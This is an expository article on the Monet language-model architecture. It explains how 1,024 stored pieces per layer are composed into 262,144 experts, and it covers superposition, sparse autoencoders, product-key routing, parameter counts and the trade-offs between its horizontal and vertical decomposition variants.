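# Monet: language models built from 262,144 composed experts per layer

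## Why build a language model from very many small experts

Monet is a language-model architecture from researchers at Korea University, KAIST and the company AIGEN Sciences. In every layer, it replaces a standard component called the feed-forward layer with 262,144 very small networks called experts, and a router gives weight to only some of them for each word. In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) hoped that each expert would learn to represent one concept, so that a person could see which knowledge the model was using and remove some of it by switching experts off. The way an ordinary transformer works explains both why having so many experts is appealing and why storing them is difficult.

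### What a neuron does, and why one neuron can mean several things

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next one. For each token it keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, and $d$ is 2,048 in the mid-sized Monet model. A stack of blocks updates this vector. Inside a block, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the feed-forward layer processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector they received. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) writes the update at layer $l$ as

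$$h^l = h^{l-1} + a^l + f^l,$$

where $a^l$ comes from attention and $f^l$ from the feed-forward layer. The running sum is the residual stream.

Leaving out biases and normalisation, the feed-forward layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x).$$

$W_1$ turns the $d$ numbers into a longer list of $m$ numbers, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU (which sets negative numbers to zero), and $W_2$ turns the result back into $d$ numbers. Each of the $m$ numbers that $\sigma$ outputs is the activation of one neuron. Written neuron by neuron, the same formula is $\sum_i \sigma(u_i^T x)\,v_i$, where $u_i$ is a row of $W_1$ and $v_i$ is a column of $W_2$. Each neuron adds a multiple of $v_i$ to the residual stream, and the size of that multiple depends on how far $x$ points in the direction $u_i$. Some of the experts described below consist of exactly one such term.

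According to *Mixture of A Million Experts* (He, 2024), feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters and much of its factual knowledge. They would be a good place to look for concepts if each neuron stood for one, but many don't. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from the AI company Anthropic, describes a single neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single concept monosemantic.

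The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more concepts ("features") than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, this works only if few features are active at once and the network can tolerate some interference. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that any two have a dot product of −0.5. If one feature is active, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along the others gives −0.5, which a ReLU sets to zero. Three features then fit in two dimensions without loss. If two are active, each measures only 0.5. If all three are active, the vectors sum to zero and none of the features can be recovered.

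It is less settled how far this describes real language models. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied small artificial networks and argued that superposition also occurs in real language models, because their results are consistent with what is observed there. For instance, their model predicts a lot of polysemanticity where features are rare, and neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. They were much less sure that the geometry of their toy networks would carry over. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) also distinguishes superposition from polysemanticity, suggesting that superposition may cause some polysemantic neurons without claiming that it explains them all.

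### Separating the concepts afterwards

If features are directions and only a few are active at a time, it should be possible to find them. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, looked for a set of directions such that every activation vector is approximately a combination of a few of them. Their tool, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), is a second network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model. In the notation of *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), it takes an activation vector $h$ of length $D$ and computes

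$$z = f(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = g(W_d z + b_d).$$

The code $z$ has many more entries than $h$. Training pushes $\hat h$ towards $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero, and the language model stays frozen. To interpret an entry of $z$, a researcher collects the inputs that activate it most.

Sparse autoencoders work well enough to be useful. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied them to a one-layer transformer, and Anthropic's announcement of the paper reports that a layer of 512 neurons yielded more than 4,000 features. Cunningham, Ewart and their co-authors trained theirs with orders of magnitude less compute than the original models had needed.

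But those features belong to a second network, and the language model itself never computed with them. The second network copies the model's activations imperfectly, and the model is less accurate when it runs on the copy. Monet belongs to a different line of work, which tries to give the model separable parts from the start of training. The experts are meant to be those parts. *A research bet on SAE-like expert architectures*, a forum post that builds on Monet and on a predecessor described below, calls the goal "interpretability as a structural property of the model".

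### Mixtures of experts

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the one feed-forward layer with $N$ of them, plus a router that picks a few for each token. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used up to thousands of experts in this way while evaluating only a handful per example. In Park and colleagues' notation, expert $i$ is an ordinary small feed-forward network,

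$$E_i(x) = V_i\,\sigma(U_i x),$$

and the router holds one vector $w_i$ per expert. For a token vector $x$:

1. The router computes a score $w_i^T x$ for each of the $N$ experts.
2. It keeps the set $K$ of the $k$ experts with the highest scores.
3. A softmax over the kept scores gives positive weights that sum to one, $g_i = e^{w_i^T x} / \sum_{j \in K} e^{w_j^T x}$. These are the routing scores.
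4. The output is the weighted sum $\mathrm{MoE}(x) = \sum_{i \in K} g_i E_i(x)$.

The other experts do no work on this token, so a model can hold many parameters and use few of them at a time.

A language model has to deal with thousands of subjects. If a layer has, say, 64 large experts, most of them must handle many subjects each, however good the router is. So although the router decides which tokens each expert handles, these experts can be treated as units of meaning only to a limited extent.

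The best evidence that the number of experts matters comes from image models. Oldfield, Georgopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Multilinear Mixture of Experts*, fine-tuned image models with expert layers to sort pictures into 1,000 classes. With 32 experts, one of them handled alligators, limousines and a quilt. The researchers zeroed one expert's weights at a time and recorded what share of its accuracy each class lost. Removing an ideally specialised expert would reduce accuracy to zero on one class and leave the other 999 unchanged. The average distance from that ideal fell steadily as the layer grew from 32 to 1,024 experts. The average leaves out experts whose removal changed nothing, and class labels are a crude stand-in for concepts, but removing an expert tests what it contributes, while a list of the images it handles would only suggest it. The evidence for language models is weaker.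 Oldfield and colleagues listed the tokens on which each expert was most active, and some experts mixed themes. They also steered a GPT-2 model with 2,048 experts in every layer by adding a vector associated with a chosen expert to each token's vector just before the expert layer. This turned the output towards a theme such as the weather or police violence, but they picked these examples by hand, and many other experts did not steer the text in any recognisable direction.

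A huge expert count may not be the only way to get monosemantic parts. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studies neurons inside the experts of ordinary MoE models using probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a concept from the activations of a few neurons. In MoE experts, a probe with access to a single neuron often did nearly as well as one with access to many. Single-neuron probes did much worse in dense models, which use every feed-forward weight for every token. Across the twelve models studied, units were closer to monosemantic the fewer experts a model used at once. So an expert that covers many subjects may still contain neurons that each respond to only one. Tiny experts could also let the router itself select individual concepts, so that switching off a concept would only require changing the routing scores.

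There is a second reason to want many small experts, and it has nothing to do with interpretability. He starts from a scaling law for MoE models in which the loss falls as three things grow: the total parameter count $P$, the amount of training data, and the granularity $G$, meaning the number of experts active per token. The number of parameters active per token, $P_{\text{active}}$, has to stay small because it drives the cost of computation. Each expert then has $P_{\text{active}}/G$ parameters, and the number of experts is

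$$N = \frac{P \cdot G}{P_{\text{active}}}.$$

Raising $P$ and $G$ while keeping $P_{\text{active}}$ fixed therefore means using more and smaller experts. The smallest possible expert has a single neuron, $e_i(x) = \sigma(u_i^T x)\,v_i$, and is one term of the sum that an ordinary feed-forward layer computes.

### Choosing among a million experts

A router for a million experts needs a lot of computation. With $N = 1{,}024^2 = 1{,}048{,}576$ experts and vectors of length 2,048, step 1 above takes about 2.1 billion multiplications per token before any expert has run.

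The way out predates this use of it. Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, wanted a layer that could look up a few entries in a very large table of stored vectors. Each entry has a key, and the layer returns the entries whose keys best match a query that it computes from the token vector. (Park and colleagues, restating the method, split the token vector itself.) The trick is to avoid storing $N$ separate keys. The layer stores two lists of $\sqrt N$ half-length sub-keys, $c_1, c_2, \dots$ and $c'_1, c'_2, \dots$, and key $(i, j)$ is simply $c_i$ followed by $c'_j$. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the two halves of the query, the score of key $(i,j)$ splits into two parts:

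$$q^T k_{ij} = q_1^T c_i + q_2^T c'_j.$$

The search then scores all $\sqrt N$ sub-keys in the first list against $q_1$ and keeps the best $k$. It does the same in the second list with $q_2$. Pairing each sub-key kept from the first list with each one kept from the second gives $k^2$ candidates. The search adds the two scores in each pair and keeps the $k$ pairs with the highest totals.

This is exact. If $c_i$ is not among the top $k$ sub-keys in the first list, then $k$ other sub-keys score higher than it. Pairing each of them with $c'_j$ gives $k$ pairs that score higher than $(i, j)$, so $(i, j)$ cannot be in the true top $k$.

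With a million keys, each of the two lists has 1,024 entries. Scoring them takes about 2.1 million multiplications instead of 2.1 billion, and with $k = 16$ only 256 candidate pairs remain to compare. Lample and colleagues also estimate that this reduces computation about a thousandfold. In their experiments, a 12-layer transformer with one such memory of 262,144 entries predicted news text slightly better than a 24-layer transformer without one, and ran twice as fast.

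PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval) keeps the earlier layer's search, but each key leads to a one-neuron expert instead of a fixed vector. Eight "heads" each form their own query and retrieve 16 experts from a shared pool of 1,048,576. That makes 128 active neurons, counting an expert again each time another head retrieves it. If each head retrieved just one expert, the layer would be an ordinary feed-forward layer with eight neurons, chosen anew for each token.

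He replaced only the middle block's feed-forward layer and compared the designs at equal training compute by their perplexity on web text, where lower is better. At the larger of two compute budgets, the dense model scored 18.31, an MoE with 128 full-sized experts 17.12, the product-key memory 17.36 and PEER 16.45. With the number of active experts fixed at 128, increasing the pool from 16,384 to 1,048,576 experts lowered perplexity from 23.47 to 20.64, and practically every expert was used. He measured efficiency and did not examine what individual experts respond to.

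### Storing them

Product keys make the search cheap and leave storage as it was. The keys come in halves that combine freely, but behind each of the $N$ keys sits an expert with its own weights, and the layer has to hold all of them. A one-neuron expert consists of two vectors, $u$ and $v$, of length $d$. At width 2,048 that makes

$$2 \times 2{,}048 \times 1{,}048{,}576 = 4{,}294{,}967{,}296$$

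parameters, or about 4.3 billion per layer. The number of heads doesn't change this, since they share the pool. In a model with 24 layers the experts come to 103 billion parameters, the figure that Park and colleagues give for a model that would use only 1.3 billion of its parameters on any token. At two bytes per parameter that is roughly 206 gigabytes. Settling for 262,144 experts still means about 26 billion parameters.

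Using PEER in only one layer, as Xu Owen He did, avoids the memory needed to store its experts in every layer. But this works poorly for someone who wants to find and remove knowledge, because a model's knowledge is spread over many layers, and what the other layers hold would stay in ordinary neurons.

Compressing the experts is another option, and Oldfield and colleagues had already tried it. They treat the weights of all $N$ experts as one three-dimensional block of numbers and never store the block. In the simpler of their two versions, the matrix of expert $n$ is

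$$W_n = \sum_{r=1}^{R} c_{rn}\, a_r b_r^T,$$

so all experts draw on the same $R$ pairs of input and output directions, and an expert's own contribution is a list of $R$ mixing coefficients. For inputs of length $I$ and outputs of length $O$, storage drops from $N \cdot I \cdot O$ numbers to $R(N + I + O)$. In a GPT-2 model with 256 experts per block, that took the feed-forward parameters from 14.5 billion to 57 million. The cost in quality was small: a validation loss of 2.893, against 2.876 for the ordinary model of the same size.

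In the basic version of this design, the parameter count grows linearly with $N$, though with a gentle slope. Park and colleagues set the design aside because of this linear growth, but the two-level version in the appendix to *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* avoids it. In that version, two routers choose independently, and every pair of choices defines an expert. The resulting $N_1 \times N_2$ experts need $R(N_1 + N_2 + I + O)$ parameters. With 512 choices at each level, there are 262,144 experts, but $N_1 + N_2$ is only 1,024. It was therefore already possible before Monet for the parameter count to grow with the square root of the number of experts.

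The more solid difference is in what counts as an expert. In a single layer of the multilinear design, the experts are purely linear maps. In its GPT-2 models, each block blends the experts' first matrices, applies the nonlinear function once to the blend, and then blends their second matrices. In the standard MoE formula, each expert applies $\sigma$ to its own input before the outputs are added, so its output is a separate term that one can inspect or delete. Monet keeps $\sigma$ inside the expert and saves memory by assembling each expert from two stored pieces. It also works at a larger scale, up to 4.1 billion parameters, compared with 124 million for the GPT-2 models.

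Park and colleagues asked whether a language model could have hundreds of thousands of small experts in every layer, trained together with the rest of the network, while using about as much memory as a dense model. They also asked whether experts trained this way would be monosemantic.

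## How 1,024 pieces make 262,144 experts

Product keys reduce the computation needed for the search because each half-key is part of many keys. Monet reuses pieces of the experts' weights in the same way. Every layer stores two sets of 512 pieces, and any piece from the first set can join any piece from the second, which gives 512 × 512 = 262,144 experts. Park and colleagues tried two ways of splitting an expert. Horizontal decomposition (HD) puts the expert's first matrix in one piece and its second matrix in the other. Vertical decomposition (VD) splits both matrices, so each piece has some input weights and some output weights.

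### Cutting between the two matrices

In HD, a piece of the first set is an input matrix $U_i$ with $m$ rows and $d$ columns, plus a bias $b^1_i$, which is a list of $m$ constants to add. A piece of the second set is an output matrix $V_j$ with $d$ rows and $m$ columns, plus a bias $b^2_j$ of length $d$. The composed expert $(i, j)$ is

$$E_{ij}(x) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i x + b^1_i) + b^2_j.$$

The input piece turns the token vector into $m$ hidden values, and the output piece turns those back into a vector of length $d$. Monet's $\sigma$ is the squared ReLU. The 1.4B model has $d = 2{,}048$ and $m = 16$.

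A toy version with four pieces in each set has 16 experts. Let the token vector have two entries, give each expert a single hidden neuron, and leave out the biases. Each input piece is then a row of two numbers, say (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). For the token vector $x = (1, 2)$, multiplying each row by $x$ gives 1, 2, 3 and −1, and the squared ReLU turns these into the hidden values 1, 4, 9 and 0. If the output pieces happen to contain the same four pairs of numbers, the 16 experts produce these outputs:

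| | Output piece 1: (1, 0) | Output piece 2: (0, 1) | Output piece 3: (1, 1) | Output piece 4: (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input piece 1, hidden value 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Input piece 2, hidden value 4 | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | (4, 4) | (4, −4) |
| Input piece 3, hidden value 9 | (9, 0) | (0, 9) | (9, 9) | (9, −9) |
| Input piece 4, hidden value 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

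The eight pieces take 16 numbers to store. Sixteen separate experts would take 64.

The layer adds up the experts' outputs, weighted by their routing scores. One router scores the input pieces and another scores the output pieces. The score of expert $(i, j)$ is the score of input piece $i$ times the score of output piece $j$. Suppose the first router gives 0.5 each to input pieces 2 and 3, and the second gives 0.25 to output piece 1 and 0.75 to output piece 2. Four experts are active: (2, 1) and (3, 1) with a score of 0.125 each, and (2, 2) and (3, 2) with 0.375 each. The weighted sum of their outputs is (1.625, 4.875).

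The layer can get the same answer without assembling the four experts one by one. It averages the hidden values to get 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5, averages the output pieces to get (0.25, 0.75), and multiplies the two to get (1.625, 4.875) again. The 1.4B model does this in eight parallel heads, each with its own routing scores, and adds the results.

Each expert's number encodes its two pieces. Park and colleagues' example code arranges the scores so that expert $(i, j)$ has the number $512i + j$, counting from zero. By that numbering, expert 73,329, which their paper associates with U.S. states, combines piece 143 of the first set with piece 113 of the second.

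### What a layer has to store

One HD layer of the 1.4B model contains the following parameters:

| Stored part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Input matrices $U_i$ | 512 × 16 × 2,048 | 16,777,216 |
| Input biases $b^1_i$ | 512 × 16 | 8,192 |
| Output matrices $V_j$ | 512 × 2,048 × 16 | 16,777,216 |
| Output biases $b^2_j$ | 512 × 2,048 | 1,048,576 |
| Total | | 34,611,200 |

A single composed expert uses 67,600 of these numbers. Storing all 262,144 experts separately would take about 17.7 billion parameters, 17.2 billion for the matrices and the rest for the biases. Composing them reduces this by a factor of exactly 512, because each piece takes part in 512 experts, so the layer stores about 132 numbers per expert.

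These figures agree with the size of the full model. The 24 layers of experts contain 831 million parameters, attention adds 403 million, and the routers add 101 million. The tables that convert tokens to vectors and back add another 131 million if the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. The total is 1.465 billion, which matches the count Park and colleagues report. The download page for the HD model, MonetLLM's *monet-hd-1.4B-100BT-hf*, lists a weights file of 2.93 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter.

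The 512 input pieces have 512 × 16 = 8,192 hidden neurons in total. Monet's matrices contain 33,554,432 weights, the same number as an ordinary feed-forward layer of the same width with 8,192 hidden neurons. Monet adds only about a million output biases, or 3%. The same holds for the other two model sizes. Park and colleagues chose an expert hidden size of 12 for the 850M model and 24 for the 4.1B model, so the hidden neurons of all pieces again add up to four times the model's width. Monet divides roughly the storage of a dense layer among its experts, whereas adding experts to a conventional mixture of experts increases what the model can store.

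The paper's claim that parameters grow with the square root of the number of experts assumes a fixed hidden size. With 1,024 pieces per set instead of 512, a layer would have about a million experts and twice the parameters. To have a million experts without growing, it would have to halve the hidden size to 8. If the hidden neurons of all pieces always add up to $4d$, the hidden size of one expert is

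$$m = \frac{4d}{\sqrt N},$$

so more experts means narrower ones.

At $m = 16$ the experts are narrow. The output of expert $(i, j)$ depends on the token vector only through the 16 numbers $U_i x$ and, apart from its constant bias, is a combination of the 16 columns of $V_j$. Both matrices therefore have rank at most 16, though the width would allow 2,048. PEER's one-neuron experts are narrower, with rank 1, but each has weights that no other expert uses.

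Other designs that compress their experts involve a similar choice. In the simpler version of the multilinear design, the number $R$ of shared directions limits each expert's rank. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* compares layers with as many parameters as one dense linear layer, so the researchers had to lower the rank whenever they added experts. With 512 experts, the simpler version allowed a rank of at most 165.

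A later design gets around this limit by having its experts share even more. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replaced feed-forward layers of finished language models with a "mixture of decoders". All experts in such a layer use the same hidden values $z$ and the same output matrix $D$, and expert $n$ computes

$$c_n * (D^T z),$$

where $*$ multiplies entry by entry. The only thing that belongs to the expert is the list $c_n$ of scaling factors, one for each entry of the output. As long as none of the factors is zero, the expert's matrix has the same rank as $D$. In Pythia-1.4B, a model with the same width as Monet's 1.4B and also 8,192 hidden neurons per layer, one such layer had 57,330 experts and 268 million parameters. These experts have full rank, but they differ from one another only in how they rescale a common output. A Monet expert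 in HD can read different directions from its neighbours and write to different ones.

### Cutting through both matrices

In VD, a left piece $i$ contains half of an expert's hidden neurons, eight in the 1.4B model, with their input weights $U^1_i$. It also has all the weights that write to the first half of the output vector, $V^{11}_i$ and $V^{12}_i$. A right piece $j$ contains the other eight neurons, with input weights $U^2_j$, and the weights $V^{21}_j$ and $V^{22}_j$ that write to the second half. The composed expert is

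$$E_{ij}(x) = \begin{bmatrix} V^{11}_i & V^{12}_i \\ V^{21}_j & V^{22}_j \end{bmatrix} \sigma\!\left( \begin{bmatrix} U^1_i \\ U^2_j \end{bmatrix} x + \begin{bmatrix} b^{11}_i \\ b^{21}_j \end{bmatrix} \right) + \begin{bmatrix} b^{12}_i \\ b^{22}_j \end{bmatrix}.$$

Each piece has 33,800 parameters, so the 1,024 pieces have 34,611,200 in total, the same as in HD. Four left and four right pieces would again make 16 experts.

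The difference shows when one multiplies the blocks out. Let $a_i = \sigma(U^1_i x + b^{11}_i)$ be the hidden values of the left piece and $c_j = \sigma(U^2_j x + b^{21}_j)$ those of the right piece. Then

$$E_{ij}(x) = \begin{bmatrix} V^{11}_i a_i + b^{12}_i \\ 0 \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ V^{22}_j c_j + b^{22}_j \end{bmatrix} + \begin{bmatrix} V^{12}_i c_j \\ V^{21}_j a_i \end{bmatrix}.$$

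The first term depends only on the left piece, the second only on the right piece, and the third, which contains the cross terms, on both.

In a small example, the output has two entries and each piece has one hidden neuron. The left piece has hidden value 4 and writes to the first entry, with weight 1 on its own hidden value and 2 on its partner's. The right piece has hidden value 1 and writes to the second entry, with weight −1 on its own hidden value and 3 on its partner's. The expert's output is (1 × 4 + 2 × 1, 3 × 4 − 1 × 1) = (6, 11). If the right piece is replaced by one with hidden value 3, weight 2 on its own value and 1 on its partner's, the output becomes (1 × 4 + 2 × 3, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3) = (10, 10). The first entry rises from 6 to 10, but it still includes the 4 that comes from the left piece alone, as it would with any partner.

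So a VD expert is partly a pair and partly two separate units that happen to be active together. If training drove the cross weights $V^{12}$ and $V^{21}$ to zero, the layer would reduce to 1,024 independent small networks, and the number 262,144 would only count the ways of switching on two of them. If the cross weights are large, the pairing matters a great deal. One could measure this by taking two left pieces $i, i'$ and two right pieces $j, j'$ and computing

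$$E_{ij}(x) - E_{i'j}(x) - E_{ij'}(x) + E_{i'j'}(x).$$

Everything that belongs to a single piece cancels, and what remains comes from the cross terms.

### What the experts have in common

HD has no such separate units, apart from the output biases, but its experts share pieces in another way. All 512 experts with the same $i$ compute the same hidden values, because those values depend only on $U_i$ and $b^1_i$. In the toy table, every expert in the third row has the hidden value 9. Experts with the same $i$ therefore detect the same thing in the token vector but differ in what they add to the residual stream in response. The 512 experts with the same $j$ can only write in the same 16 directions. No weight belongs to a single expert, and only the connection between its two pieces is particular to expert $(i, j)$.

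Because experts share pieces, each output piece has to work with many input pieces, a constraint that separately stored experts would not have. The third hidden value of any input piece always multiplies the third column of $V_j$. If one input piece used its third neuron for chemical formulas and another used it for place names, that column would have to produce useful output for both. Training can reduce this problem by making pairings of incompatible pieces rare, but it can't give $V_j$ different weights for each input piece.

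Sharing also limits which experts a head can activate together. A head activates every combination of the pieces it selects from each set, so in the routing example above, the head could not use experts (2, 1) and (3, 2) without also using (2, 2) and (3, 1). Two heads can avoid this if one selects only (2, 1) and the other only (3, 2), which is one reason for having several heads.

Sharing pieces makes it harder to say what a single expert stands for. *Interpretable by Construction* is a forum post on SAE-like expert architectures that builds on Monet. Its author and a commenter discuss a problem that affects any design with several active units. One unit active alone might mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird", so looking at each unit separately would miss the third meaning. The author proposes checking whether pairs of experts are active together in patterns that their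 separate activity does not predict. In Monet, this test would have to account for experts that share a piece, which are often active together simply because of how the layer builds them. The post's own architecture instead uses small rank-1 experts with independent weights, each simple enough to describe directly.

Pruning expert $(i, j)$ sets its routing score to zero but leaves both pieces in the model, where each still takes part in 511 other experts. In VD, pruning one expert removes only part of each piece's own contribution. Suppose a head gives 0.5 to left piece $i$ and 0.4 to right piece $j$, so their expert has a score of 0.2. Summed over all partners, the left piece's own term $V^{11}_i a_i$ has weight 0.5 before pruning and 0.3 afterwards, if nothing rescales the remaining scores. Removing that term completely would require pruning every active expert that contains the piece.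 Once any pair is pruned, the scores are no longer simple products, so the shortcut of averaging each set separately no longer gives the right answer.

Sharing pieces may help training. A Monet piece receives a training signal whenever any of the 512 experts that use it is active, while a PEER expert's weights receive one only when the router selects that expert. *Research Log*, an informal forum post about experiments with both architectures, reports that Monet trains better than PEER and gives this as the reason, but includes no figures. The post also describes distilling a trained Monet model into a PEER model, which means training the PEER model to imitate the Monet model. This seemed to work quite well, though it took some extra computation. If it also works at larger scale, one could train with shared pieces and still end up with experts that have their own weights.

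### A feed-forward layer with a shuffle in the middle

An HD layer has the same matrices as an ordinary feed-forward layer, so one can also describe it as a modified version of that layer. The 512 input pieces, stacked vertically, form the first matrix, and the 512 output pieces, placed side by side, form the second. The hidden layer between them has 8,192 neurons in 512 blocks of 16. In an ordinary layer, the hidden values of each block always go to the output weights of the same block.

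To run expert (1, 3), an HD layer does something else:

1. It keeps the hidden values of block 1 and sets the other blocks to zero.
2. It moves these 16 values from block 1 to block 3.
3. It applies the output weights of block 3.

The first step alone would give a sparse feed-forward layer with 512 experts, each a fixed pair of input and output weights. The move in the second step adds the other 261,632. On this reading, sparsity pushes the blocks to specialise, much as it does the entries of a sparse autoencoder, while the move lets the layer combine specialised parts in many ways. This plausibly explains why experts could become monosemantic, but it doesn't guarantee that they do.

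In practice several experts are active at once, so step 2 mixes blocks instead of moving one. Let $a_i$ now stand for the 16 hidden values of input piece $i$, and add up the scores of each expert over the heads:

$$G_{ij} = \sum_{h=1}^{8} g^1_{hi}\, g^2_{hj}.$$

Output piece $j$ then receives the mixture $\sum_i G_{ij} a_i$. An ordinary feed-forward layer corresponds to a $G$ with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so each output piece gets its own block unchanged. Monet cannot produce that matrix, which has rank 512. Each head contributes the product of one column and one row, which has rank 1, so eight heads give $G$ a rank of at most 8. An HD layer with eight heads could reproduce the ordinary connections for at most eight blocks at a time. It has many more possible connections than the ordinary layer, but the rank limit restricts the patterns in which it can use them on any one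 token.

### 128 numbers per token

The restriction becomes more concrete if one follows what a head passes on. Park and colleagues reorder the sums in an HD layer so that it adds over the input pieces first. Within head $h$, this gives

$$s_h = \sum_{i=1}^{512} g^1_{hi}\,\sigma(U_i x + b^1_i),$$

a list of 16 numbers. The output of the layer is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{512} V_j \sum_{h=1}^{8} g^2_{hj}\, s_h \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{512} b^2_j \sum_{h=1}^{8} g^2_{hj}.$$

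The input pieces appear only inside $s_1, \dots, s_8$, so everything they compute has to pass through 8 × 16 = 128 numbers per token. In the toy example, with one head and one hidden neuron, the output pieces received only the number 6.5, which could have come from 4 and 9 or from 6 and 7. The code in Park and colleagues' appendix follows the same order. It computes all 8,192 hidden values, reduces them to an 8 × 16 array, and then spreads that array over the 512 output pieces.

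Some information reaches the output without passing through these 128 numbers. The second router's scores also depend on the token, and they determine how the layer mixes the output matrices $V_j$ and biases $b^2_j$. The bias sum works like a small lookup table with 512 stored vectors. The layer can therefore write in many directions across different tokens, but for any given set of second-router scores, its output varies in at most 128 dimensions out of 2,048. This limit matters more because Monet computes routing scores only once every four layers. In the other three layers, the scores come from an earlier version of the token vector, so anything an HD layer takes from its current input has to go through the 128 numbers.

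VD has a way around them. Take the term $V^{11}_i a_i$, which belongs to the left piece alone (with $a_i$ again standing for the left piece's eight hidden values). Adding it up over all right pieces multiplies it by the sum of the second router's scores, and these sum to one in each head. What remains is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{512} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{8} g^1_{hi}\Big)\, V^{11}_i a_i.$$

Each left piece multiplies its own hidden values by its own output weights before the layer adds anything up. If the eight heads together select 100 different left pieces, 800 hidden values reach the first half of the output directly. The right pieces have the same kind of direct path to the second half. Only the cross terms go through a bottleneck, with 64 numbers in each direction.

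This might be why VD has higher average benchmark scores than HD at all three model sizes, although Park and colleagues don't give this explanation, which is inferred from the formulas. Work on mixtures of decoders offers some support for it. Oldfield and colleagues point out that a sparse feed-forward layer with $K$ active neurons can only write in $K$ dimensions, and suspect that this limits how well it can imitate a dense layer. In four models with up to 3 billion parameters, their full-rank experts imitated the original layers more accurately than such sparse layers did. But those layers were trained to copy existing ones, while Monet trains its layers from scratch with the rest of the model, which may learn to compensate for a narrow layer.

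The three sizes of Monet offer a rough check on whether the bottleneck is the main cause of the gap between HD and VD. The bottleneck has 72 numbers for a width of 1,536 in the 850M model, 128 for 2,048 in the 1.4B model, and 288 for 3,072 in the 4.1B model, so it widens from about 5% of the width to 9%. If it were the main cause, the gap should narrow as the models grow, but the gap is largest for the middle size. This is weak evidence either way, since there is one model per size and the differences are about one or two percentage points.

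Another possible cause is that every hidden value in HD has to work with whichever output pieces the second router selects, while in VD this applies only to the cross terms. Training both variants with 16 heads instead of eight could help separate the two explanations. This would double the bottleneck's width without changing the experts' weights, so if the bottleneck is the cause, HD should gain more than VD.

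If VD scores better because of the direct path, the same path also makes its experts harder to interpret, since it is the part of VD that belongs to single pieces and not to pairs. The code-writing, chat and image-reading models that Park and colleagues released are all VD models, so every expert in them is partly made of two separate units, each shared with 511 other experts.

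## How tokens are routed, and what training and running cost

The examples so far took the two routers' scores as given. Every head has its own routing weights, and for one token, head $h$ computes the scores like this:

1. The first router takes the dot product of the token vector with 512 learned vectors, one for each piece of the first set. The second router does the same for the second set, with 512 vectors of its own.
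2. Each router keeps the pieces with the highest results.
3. A softmax over the kept results gives the scores $g^1_{hi}$ of the first set, which sum to one. Another softmax gives the scores $g^2_{hj}$ of the second set. All other pieces score zero.
4. As before, the score of composed expert $(i, j)$ is the product $g_{hij} = g^1_{hi}\, g^2_{hj}$.

The products also sum to one in each head, so the eight heads of the 1.4B model give the experts a total weight of 8 for each token.

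In Park and colleagues' formulas, each router reads only half of the token vector, as in their account of product-key search, but in the released models both routers read all of it. The parameter counts match the released version. Each pair of routers has two lists of 512 vectors of length 2,048 for each of eight heads, which makes 16.8 million parameters, and six pairs make the 101 million in the total above. Half-length vectors would need half as many.

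### Four pairs at once

Suppose a head keeps pieces 2 and 5 of the first set, with dot products of 1.4 and 0, and pieces 1 and 3 of the second set, with 0.4 and 0. After the softmax, the scores are about 0.8 and 0.2 in the first set and 0.6 and 0.4 in the second. Four experts are then active:

| | Second set, piece 1: 0.6 | Second set, piece 3: 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First set, piece 2: 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
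| First set, piece 5: 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

PEER would keep only the best few of these pairs, but a Monet head has to use all four. If only experts (2, 1) and (5, 3) were useful for this token, a single head that weighted them equally could give them at most 0.25 each, and the two useless pairs would then get 0.25 each as well. Adding a second head partly overcomes this limit. If one head favours (2, 1) and the other (5, 3), each giving 0.9 to its preferred piece in each set and 0.1 to the other, the summed scores are 0.82 for each useful expert and 0.18 for each useless one.

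An example in Park and colleagues' code repository shows how many experts this activates. It runs the 1.4B VD model on the phrase "City and County of San Francisco" and counts each expert in the first routing group whose scores across the eight heads add up to more than 0.01. "County" has 102 such experts, "and" has 16 and "of" has 11. The other three words and the marker that opens the text each have between 60 and 70. Even 102 is only 0.04% of the experts in a layer, but the architecture in *Interpretable by Construction* allows at most 12 per layer for each token. The counts depend on the 0.01 threshold, because many more experts have tiny but nonzero scores.

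### A threshold instead of a sort

A router normally sorts the pieces to find the highest-scoring ones, which is inefficient on the chips that train these models. Monet instead estimates a cut-off score using batch normalisation, a standard operation that subtracts the mean of a batch of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. It normalises the scores separately for each head, over all tokens in the batch and all 512 pieces.

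If the normalised numbers follow a bell curve, the cut-off for keeping any given share of them is known in advance. By default, the released code aims to keep 32 of 512 pieces, or one in sixteen, which puts the cut-off at 1.534 standard deviations above the mean. The router keeps every piece above the cut-off, or just the highest one if none reaches it. The softmax then uses the original dot products, not the normalised ones.

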